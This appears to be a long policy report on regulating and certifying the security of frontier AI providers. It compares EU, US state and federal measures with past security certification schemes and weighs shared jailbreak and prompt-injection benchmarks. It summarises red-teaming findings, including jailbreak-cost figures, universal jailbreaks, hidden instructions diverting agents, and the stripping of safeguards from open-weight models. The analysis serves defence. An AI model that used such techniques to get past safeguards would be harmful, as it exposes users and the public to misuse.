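An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal. For instance, a company should keep a register of every device that stores model weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and review at least every six months who has access. An inspector could check most of these measures in an afternoon. A company may replace any measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

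The code is stricter about outside tests of models than about outside tests of security. Independent evaluators must examine a model unless it is similar to one already found safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A company needs independent reviews of its security only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and few companies are likely to say that theirs is.

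The most useful part for comparison is the Model Report, which a company gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model. The report must include all relevant test results and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If something seriously undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must update the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, the company normally provides an update at least every six months.

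The AI Office can therefore see much of what buyers can't find in system cards, such as the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. It could use this information to compare companies or work out a reasonable pass mark. Buyers won't see the reports unless the companies publish them, because the Act protects confidential information. The reported tests will also still differ between companies.

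How well the office can use these reports depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the code for five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026, and that month it asked developers to detail their security practices.

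### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, and takes national and international standards into account. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

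Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. As passed in 2025, the law counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would not have to report a theft alone if nobody was hurt, even though its security had failed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same approach, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year from 2028, under SB 315.

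California has started to organise AI auditors before requiring audits. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the autumn. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity. These rules should make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified or biased auditor, but they govern only auditors' conduct, and auditors still need a standard for judging the models.

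Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that on 18 November a four-person panel convened by Newsom recommended mandatory testing by independent auditors and state standards for safety, security and transparency. The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyber attacks by its agents, so a court may decide what OpenAI owed the victims before any regulator writes a standard.

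### Federal review before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) reports that a model's cyber capability, measured by a classified benchmark, triggers the request, and that the administration decides what counts as a "covered frontier model".

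This benchmark measures how useful a model could be for hacking, not how well its safeguards work. A model that scores very high might be almost impossible to jailbreak, while one that scores just under the threshold would escape review even with no working filters. So if the government published every score, a bank choosing between two services would still learn little about which was better protected.

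The order also calls for a framework for the reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished it in August but had not published it by September. Semafor adds that officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and don't plan to release the details. Those two companies may therefore know more about the criteria than their smaller competitors or their customers.

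Formally, participation in the framework is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If the group is right, developers already need approval in practice, and the public can't tell what they must prove to get it.

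The American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would make the reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model before release, and 30 more if needed. The developer would have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, and would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Josh Gottheimer, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

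The government is short of capacity too. Its civilian testing centre, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre has had no permanent head for months and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this could bias the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more attention and money.

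### Voluntary audits and British tests

Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and it does not set a level of security that the companies must reach.

Britain has no law requiring developers to submit models for security testing, so AISI depends on their consent. It can't insist on early access to a model, enough time to test it, or access to a filter's internal workings, all of which affect what its testers find. A developer that expects a bad result can also refuse. AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks is more striking because it comes from companies that agreed to be tested.

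British data protection law still requires companies to keep personal data secure, and the regulator can fine those that don't. But companies only have to take appropriate measures, and the law again doesn't specify how often a prompt injection may succeed before a company is in breach.

### Audits against a company's own policy

Americans for Responsible Innovation distinguishes between auditing whether a company follows its published framework (compliance) and auditing whether that framework is good enough (adequacy). The group points out that the state laws requiring companies to publish frameworks do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

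An audit that checks companies against their own promises can fail the more secure one. Suppose company A promises to protect its weights to RAND's SL2, which is enough to stop individual hackers, and does so. Company B promises all 262 of the SL3 controls and implements 255 of them. The auditor will pass A and fail B, although B's weights are almost certainly harder to steal. In California, B, but not A, could also be fined for breaking its framework. B therefore has a reason to promise less next year.

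Companies can also change the policies that auditors check them against. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company updates the framework and approves changes, and Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026. The EU code at least requires a log of what changed and why. Auditors who checked each of the twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* against that developer's own policy would apply twelve different standards, so a buyer couldn't rank the companies by the results.

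Checking compliance is still worthwhile because it can expose a company that skips tests it promised to run or leaves weights on an unregistered server. Outsiders otherwise learn of such failures only from a leak or a whistleblower. If a framework named a published list of controls, or a maximum attack success rate under a specified test, an auditor could check compliance with it as strictly as with any official standard, without a new law. But none of the frameworks that SaferAI's researchers scored sets such a maximum.

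Without a shared standard, two auditors asked to judge adequacy as well as compliance could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company would have good reason to hire the more lenient one. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants private auditors to check only compliance. It regards adequacy as a question of public policy that the government should never delegate.

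### Proposals from auditors, companies and critics

People who audit AI companies acknowledge that their position is weak. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they can keep working with them. The governor's panel suggested that the state could license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and perhaps decide which auditor each company gets. Assigning auditors would remove much of the pressure, because they would no longer depend on the companies they audit for future work.

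Brundage (2026), writing with contributors from Yale, SaferAI and the product-testing company UL Solutions, among others, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Miles Brundage's institute promotes AI auditing, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but companies' system cards support it, since the figures in them can't be compared with one another.

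Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks there is no healthy market of private auditors yet. It proposes that government examiners do all the work at first. Each company would later choose an accredited private auditor to work alongside them. In the last phase, two private auditors would cover each area of risk, one chosen by the company and one assigned by the government. Having two would show when one was too lenient. The government would also continue to do some examinations itself. The plan depends on skilled public examiners from the start, and a centre with $10 million and no permanent head could hardly supply them.

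The largest companies say they want mandatory rules. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment and mandatory pre-release evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

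Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was foreseeable in the near future. The disaster would have to be expected to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape. A model that was easy to jailbreak could therefore stay on sale unless the government could show that such a disaster was close. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has been that serious. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prefer it to a growing number of state rules.

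Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the outline would set mandatory safety thresholds, let the government block models that fail independent tests, and give evaluators "employee-like access" inside companies. Thresholds set in law would give auditors a common measure, provided everyone ran the same tests. Some lawmakers consider the proposal too weak and want to ban AI that people can't control.

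Critics mostly object to companies setting the standards. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for mandatory, independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, has written a security standard that it hopes governments will use, so it might benefit if the Senate agreed. Senator Maria Cantwell's six principles for regulating frontier AI also include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026).

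*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) states the measurement problem most plainly. It is an unsigned policy proposal, not a bill. Under the heading "No common measuring stick", it says that AI has no agreed way to identify when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed safeguards for each level of danger. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write a scale of danger levels and matching safeguards within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal examiners inside the companies would then test whether each model's safeguards matched its level and protected it from theft and misuse.

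Six months looks optimistic, because RAND's experts couldn't agree on what the top security levels require and government testers are still working out how to measure agents. The proposal would also leave the hardest choice to the agencies, which is whether to require specific safeguards, such as a filter or a locked server room, or results, such as a maximum success rate for a specified kind of attacker.

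People also disagree about who should write the rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for one federal statute that overrides state law, because differing state laws are costly and confusing. The cost may be modest so far for security frameworks, since a company can probably use much the same document in several states, but it would rise if each state wrote its own technical tests. In the House, Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

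Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The first annual audits in Illinois may well begin before auditors have a federal standard to use.

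## Has certification improved security in other industries?

Other industries have certified security products, payment systems and websites for decades. Testing has often made vendors fix flaws before sale, but hardly anyone has measured whether certified products and firms suffer fewer attacks. In one of the few direct comparisons, websites with the best-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than websites without it.

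### FIPS 140 and exact tests

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified data must use products that meet FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the chip or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. An accredited private laboratory tests each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results before issuing a certificate.

In part of the test, the laboratory can run the module on a set of examples and compare the results with known answers, because a standard encryption algorithm has only one correct output for a given key and message. Assessing other requirements, such as physical protection of the keys, takes more judgement.

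These tests find many faults. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that 80 of 164 modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and that 88 of 332 algorithms had security flaws. NIST's 2011 handout *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* reports that 61% of modules had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing.

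NIST concluded that without the programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That assumes vendors wouldn't have found the flaws themselves, but some may have checked less carefully because they knew a laboratory would test their products. The programme's own operators produced the figures, which count repairs rather than attacks prevented. Even so, they are good evidence that the tests catch mistakes.

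However, the programme's reviews are slow. NIST (2026) acknowledges that it has struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. A customer may therefore have to choose between a validated version and a newer one that fixes a known flaw.

An exact test can also check the wrong thing. From 2006, NIST's recommended methods included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which cryptographers later suspected of containing a back door for the NSA. A module that implemented the generator correctly could pass the test. NIST dropped the generator in 2014.

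### Common Criteria and the vendor's own claims

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. *SoK* (2026), by a working evaluator, explains that an accredited laboratory evaluates the product, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and more than 30 countries recognise the certificate.

As with a SOC 2 report, the vendor chooses what to claim. It writes a "security target" that lists the product's security functions, and the certificate confirms only those claims. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit of the American part of the scheme, two vendors had their products evaluated against a profile that covers "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system". A buyer who saw only the certificate could easily have expected protection against a determined attacker.

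The GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies and interviewed vendors, laboratories and officials. Officials said that nearly every evaluation found software flaws and led to two or three fixes on average. But a vendor could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. Much of the effort went into paperwork, which took vendors about six months to prepare before testing could begin. One laboratory had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated.

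Nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. Its managers had not collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. The lack of data made it hard to answer critics who objected to the cost. When GCN (2007) asked whether the effort was worth the money, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, answered "a resounding no". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the scheme was sound but not cost-effective.

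Later research searched public records for failures. *sec-certs* (2023) describes software that matched Common Criteria certificates with a US government database of known vulnerabilities. Even products certified at high assurance levels had critical flaws, including some that let attackers recover private keys. *SoK* describes a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a small hole in its case and a paperclip.

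*sec-certs* also identifies security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This comes closer to measuring effectiveness than a list of failures does, but it is only a correlation, and vendors that accept stricter requirements may already be better at engineering.

### PCI DSS and breaches at certified firms

Card companies' contracts require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. An assessor normally examines large merchants every year, while smaller ones usually fill in a questionnaire.

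Some firms have passed security assessments and then suffered large breaches. Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and disclosed in January 2009 that intruders had reached its systems. The intruders took data on about 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen 40 million of its customers' card numbers.

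After the Heartland breach, Visa argued that no breached firm had been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, since a firm can pass its assessment and then fall behind on updates. But PCI DSS has hundreds of requirements, and investigators can usually find one that a breached firm failed to meet. Visa's argument also implies that a certificate is weak evidence of a firm's security a few months later.

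These breaches don't show that PCI DSS is useless, because it may have prevented other attacks. A fair comparison is difficult because nearly every business that handles cards has to comply, which leaves few others to compare them with.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme began with an investigation of attacks on several large organisations. Anne W recounts in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that government experts concluded at least one of five basic controls would have stopped the attacks. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an assessor checks the organisation's self-assessment. The "Plus" certificate also requires independent technical tests. Organisations renew their certification every year.

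Fairly good evidence shows that the controls work when an organisation uses them. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, cites an analysis in which the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%.

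The evidence for the certificate itself is weaker. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. The UK government has described a later figure of 92% as "proving it works". That figure comes from the company that provides free insurance with the certificate, and Anne W does not say how it was calculated or how many claims it was based on.

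Organisations that volunteer for certification may already be more careful than others. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never joined. Users rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never joined, and thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. The insurance data may also miss some incidents, because the free policy covers only £25,000 and a firm with a larger policy elsewhere might claim on that instead.

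Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. A 92% reduction means certified organisations made eight claims for every 100 made by the same number of uncertified ones. If certification had no effect, the uncertified organisations would have to be more than 12 times as likely to claim for other reasons. The scheme probably prevented some claims, but the published data don't show how many.

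Requiring certification reduces the bias that arises when firms choose whether to certify. The NCSC describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to certify and reports about 80% fewer incidents. But comparing a company before and after certification can also mislead. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) found that organisations were more likely to improve their use of the five controls after a damaging incident. Some of them would have had a better year afterwards anyway, because unusually bad years tend not to repeat.

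### Privacy seals and adverse selection

Less trustworthy websites were more likely to obtain privacy seals, which sites displayed to reassure visitors about how they would treat personal data. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that 50 of 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The study used SiteAdvisor's automated tests of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed downloads on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

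Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which can occur when sellers know more about their own quality than buyers do. A well-known, honest shop may gain little from a seal, while a dubious site may gain many customers. If the certifier checks little, the seal therefore attracts the sites it should exclude. For a seal to be a good sign, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

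In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less.

The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. But SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. Both statements could be true even if certified sites were worse than average.

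A competing certifier, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly, and three of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. About seven would have been untrustworthy at the rate for other sites, so the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### Antivirus tests and MITRE's evaluations

Antivirus makers are a closer match for AI providers, because criminals keep changing their malware to get past antivirus products. Laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives test many products against the same recent malware and publish new results several times a year. They also count false alarms on harmless files.

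Vendors can still tune a product for the test. In 2015, three testing organisations withdrew awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 because it had submitted versions with another company's detection engine switched on, although the engine was off by default for most of its users. There is little direct evidence on whether customers who follow the tests suffer fewer infections, but the results let them compare products under the same conditions.

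MITRE evaluates products that detect intruders on company computers. Its testers imitate the methods of known attackers, and MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step. It doesn't name a winner, so vendors advertise their own interpretations of the results. Viscusi, in *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, credits the security company SentinelOne with "100% detection accuracy" across 80 simulated attacks. Its competitor Palo Alto Networks also says it detected 100% of attack techniques in two consecutive evaluations.

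A perfect score may reflect the vendor's preparation more than the product's quality. SecurityWeek quotes Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that vendors claiming 100% probably show only flattering results, use unrealistic settings or treat the evaluation as a competition. A product set to raise an alarm at almost anything would miss few attacks, but its users would soon ignore the alarms.

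Participation in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft announced in June that it was withdrawing from the 2025 round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritize its product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* also cites market conditions.

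A vendor that has already advertised a perfect score also has little to gain from another round and risks a lower score, though there is no proof that this influenced the three companies. They could leave without losing access to a market, whereas a maker of cryptographic modules that avoided FIPS 140 would lose federal customers.

### Which conditions seem to matter?

The evidence best supports the view that certification works when it tests a measurable property. FIPS 140 testing found flaws in about half or more of the cryptographic modules, and antivirus laboratories can compare products because they test them all against the same malware. TRUSTe relied mainly on what websites said about themselves, and its seal failed to identify the better ones. But FIPS 140 also has government reviewers and guaranteed demand, so its success can't be credited to exact tests alone.

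There is reasonable evidence that certificates need frequent renewal. In the GAO's survey, ten of 18 agencies complained that the certified products available were not the latest versions, and Target's certificate was only months old when thieves broke in. But renewal helps only if someone tests again. TRUSTe's members paid every year, yet TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. No study cited here compares shorter and longer renewal intervals within the same scheme.

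The evidence is mixed on whether certification is weaker when companies pay their own assessors. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site, and it decided that none of 3,416 complaints required a member to change anything. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the laboratory and negotiates the price. But BBBOnLine also charged its members, and module makers pay for FIPS 140 testing. Review by a second body, as in FIPS 140, can probably limit the pressure on a paid assessor to be lenient.

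The evidence on liability is the weakest. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligence, but his study couldn't test whether that would improve their work. Under PCI DSS, the breached firm bears most of the cost. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, but a single settlement doesn't show whether such costs make other firms more careful.

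The insurer behind Cyber Essentials loses money when a certified firm it insures makes a claim, so it has a reason to find out whether certification reduces risk. It also holds the claims records needed to compare similar firms with and without a certificate.

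## Should AI providers be held to shared security benchmarks?

Most parties to this debate want outsiders to test AI providers' defences. They disagree about whether every provider should take the same test, and whether a provider that does badly should have to improve before it can sell its service. Some arguments support only publishing comparable scores, while others support requiring a minimum score.

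### Attackers can choose the weakest provider

FAR.AI's case for a minimum rests on the attackers' freedom to choose. Timm and colleagues point out that terrorists whom one model turns away could "shop around" for another that helps them. The cost that matters for public safety is therefore the lowest one on the market:

C = min c(i), over every model i that is capable enough for the attack

Here c(i) is the cost of getting past the safeguards of model i. On FAR.AI's July averages, C was $58, the cost of breaking Grok. If Anthropic had made Claude ten times as hard to break, C would have stayed at $58. If xAI had matched Google, C would have risen to $278. It would have passed $14,200 only if both xAI and Google had caught up with the leaders. A provider can't raise C by itself unless it is the weakest, which is a good reason to set requirements for all providers.

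Models with published weights limit what such a rule could achieve. In a joint paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". FAR.AI's researchers, for example, used a jailbroken model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help draft their harmful requests, then had it answer each of the 360 requests ten times to build a marking scheme. They rated the technical requests with downloadable models because commercial ones often refused.

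DeepSeek's answers may have been wrong, so they don't prove that the model would help a real attacker. But once a downloadable model is capable enough for an attack, C is little more than the price of renting a machine. In the post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects open models to come increasingly close to today's best.

The argument therefore supports a minimum security standard only for hosted models that can do things no downloadable model can, and the benefit lasts only until downloadable models catch up. It also applies mainly to misuse, because someone who hides instructions in a plumber's estimate can't choose which AI provider the insurer uses. A criminal might still look for insurers that chose a poorly secured provider.

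### What buyers would pay for

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, and economists call the problem the market for lemons, after the American word for a defective car.

Suppose a secure AI service costs its provider $12 per thousand requests and is worth $15 to a buyer, while a weak one costs $6 and is worth $8. Half the services on sale are secure, but buyers can't tell which, so they pay at most the average value, $11.50. At that price the secure provider loses 50 cents on every thousand requests, so it leaves the market or cuts its security. Buyers then realise that only weak services are left and pay at most $8. A secure service at $13.50 would have left both sides better off, but nobody can sell one without a way to prove that it is secure, which a trusted benchmark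 would provide.

The real market has not unravelled this far. Anthropic and OpenAI built layered defences for a year or more, perhaps to protect their reputations, although they had no common benchmark on which to advertise them. Large customers can also test a service with their own attacks before they buy it. Akerlof's model still helps explain why a provider gains little from publishing a bad score on a rigorous test while a competitor publishes a good score on an easy one.

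A more serious limit of the argument is that buyers care about only some kinds of security. The insurer would pay extra for an assistant that ignores hidden instructions, because a false claim costs it money. It gains almost nothing from safeguards against biological weapons, which protect the public, and might even prefer a service that refuses fewer requests. Better information wouldn't change those incentives. Published scores could be enough to improve resistance to prompt injection, but a minimum standard for preventing misuse has to be justified by the harm to outsiders.

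### One assessment in place of many

Suppose 2,000 business customers each send a provider 150 security questions a year. The provider's staff would then write 300,000 answers, mostly repeats, and the customers couldn't check them. A single assessment that every customer accepted would save much of this work.

Governments could share assessments too. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes common standards so that an audit done for one jurisdiction would also count in another. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American testing institutes.

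But an assessment of the provider can't cover what its customers build. In advice summarised by AISI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends testing whole systems, not just models, in realistic environments, and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. A shared assessment could answer the insurer's questions about the provider's interface, serving software and weights. The insurer would still have to test its own prompts, tools and permissions, so there would be a saving, but a smaller one than the 300,000 answers suggest.

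### A fixed point for regulators

Officials who enforce laws requiring "adequate" or "appropriate" security need a standard to judge companies against. In its August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards that define adequacy, with independent checks on compliance. Lehane, who writes from inside the industry, also objects that the leading laboratories now largely set their own rules, and he wants democratically accountable standards to replace them.

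A Semafor columnist thinks it is too early to hold AI providers to shared security benchmarks. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research, and writes that hardly anyone expects to be able to certify a model as "safe". This is a good objection to a general certificate of safety, but a weaker one to a narrow requirement, such as a limit on how often hidden text may divert an agent in a specified test. Governments could set such a limit without knowing how to make a model safe in every respect, just as they could require seat belts without knowing how to prevent every crash.

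AISI does not seek to impose requirements and would settle evaluation methods before rules. Guidance from its international network explains how to make results comparable, partly by recording the settings a model ran with and the criteria used to score its answers. France's institute adds that evaluators with limited resources should first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Even a well-designed benchmark will be of little use to a regulator who hasn't decided what to do about a bad score.

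The need for a reference point is probably the best argument for shared benchmarks, because it applies to both misuse and prompt injection and does not depend on how buyers behave. But it supports only benchmarks that give similar results when different testers run them. If a law named an unreliable test, officials would have to enforce it.

### Training to the test

Once a score affects sales, companies will train their models to raise it. Some of this already happens. Timm and colleagues adapted the jailbreaks they found instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate online. A benchmark made from a fixed public list would soon measure little more than how thoroughly each company had patched the prompts on it.

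FAR.AI replies that its test covers ways of combining techniques, and that there are more than 100 million of these, too many for any company to memorise. The researchers also suggest generating millions of these attacks to train safeguards. If a model learned from them to resist a whole family of disguises, it would be more secure even though it had been trained to the test.

A tester can check whether a provider has only learned the test by keeping some attack techniques secret. Suppose that FAR.AI published 50 of its 67 techniques and held back 17. A provider that then blocked 99% of attacks built from the published techniques and 97% of attacks built from the hidden techniques would have improved its defences in general, but if it blocked only 60% of the latter, it would mostly have learned the test. Comparing the two scores takes little more work than running the test and would make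 the objection much less serious, although it wouldn't help against a kind of attack that nobody has yet invented.

A newer industry project makes this check more pressing. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), it combines shared definitions of risk, tests, and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests find. A developer can therefore download the tests together with the training meant to improve a model's results on them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has built the same risk definitions into a public index that compares open and closed models. The index's tests include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones.

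### Critics of filters and automated tests

Sander Schulhoff doubts that buyers learn much from this kind of testing. He runs HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection contest that has collected more than 600,000 attacks, and he took part in the study that broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes a typical sale. A security company runs automated attacks against a customer's model and finds thousands that work, as it would with any current model. It then sells the customer a filter that scores well on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models. He wants the leading laboratories to drop fixed test sets and report only adaptive attacks.

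His point about filters is sound, and the adaptive study supports it. But his claim that automated attacks always succeed proves less than he thinks, because FAR.AI's software found dozens of universal jailbreaks in one model and none in another. An automated test can therefore distinguish between models even if a skilled person can break all of them.

If a filter lets through one sensible attempt in a hundred, an attacker needs about 100 tries on average, however many prompts are possible. Schulhoff also argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is nearly worthless because the number of possible prompts has a million zeros, but that number doesn't affect the average. Needing only 100 tries is still a poor defence for an agent that handles money, but a benchmark can measure how many tries a filter requires, and 10,000 would be much better.

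Schulhoff reports that filters did not discourage the people in his contests. But contestants enjoy the challenge, and a criminal with easier targets might give up sooner. He also sells courses and private red teaming, which compete with some of the products he criticises.

### What could attackers learn?

A detailed benchmark could serve as a manual for attackers. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute addresses this risk through what it calls selective disclosure. Evaluators should state clearly what they tested and how, but withhold dangerous datasets and insights into working jailbreaks. Withholding this material also stops developers from training on the test. FAR.AI similarly published two shortened examples of successful jailbreaks and sent the full versions privately to the companies concerned.

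Publishing details of the defences is also risky. Cryptographers can publish their algorithms because only the key has to stay secret, and a user can replace it in seconds, but a guard classifier has no such key. In the adaptive study, attackers were more successful against one defence when they knew how it worked. If a standard prescribed one filter design for the whole industry, every attacker would start with that advantage.

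So the objection succeeds against publishing working attacks or prescribing particular filters. It doesn't justify hiding the score or the rules for counting it.

### Low minimums and old ones

A company that already meets a benchmark has less reason to improve. Suppose attacks succeed against four services 1%, 1%, 20% and 40% of the time, and a new standard allows 5%. The two weak providers improve to 5%. If the two strong ones see no reward for staying at 1%, they may let their rates rise to 5% as well. The public would then be safer from attackers who seek out the weakest service, since its rate would have fallen from 40% to 5%. But customers of the two strong providers would face five times the risk of a hijacked assistant.

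A published score would reduce this temptation, because a provider at 1% could still advertise its lead over one at 5%. A pass mark with a public score therefore seems better than either alone. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard and leaderboard come close to this arrangement.

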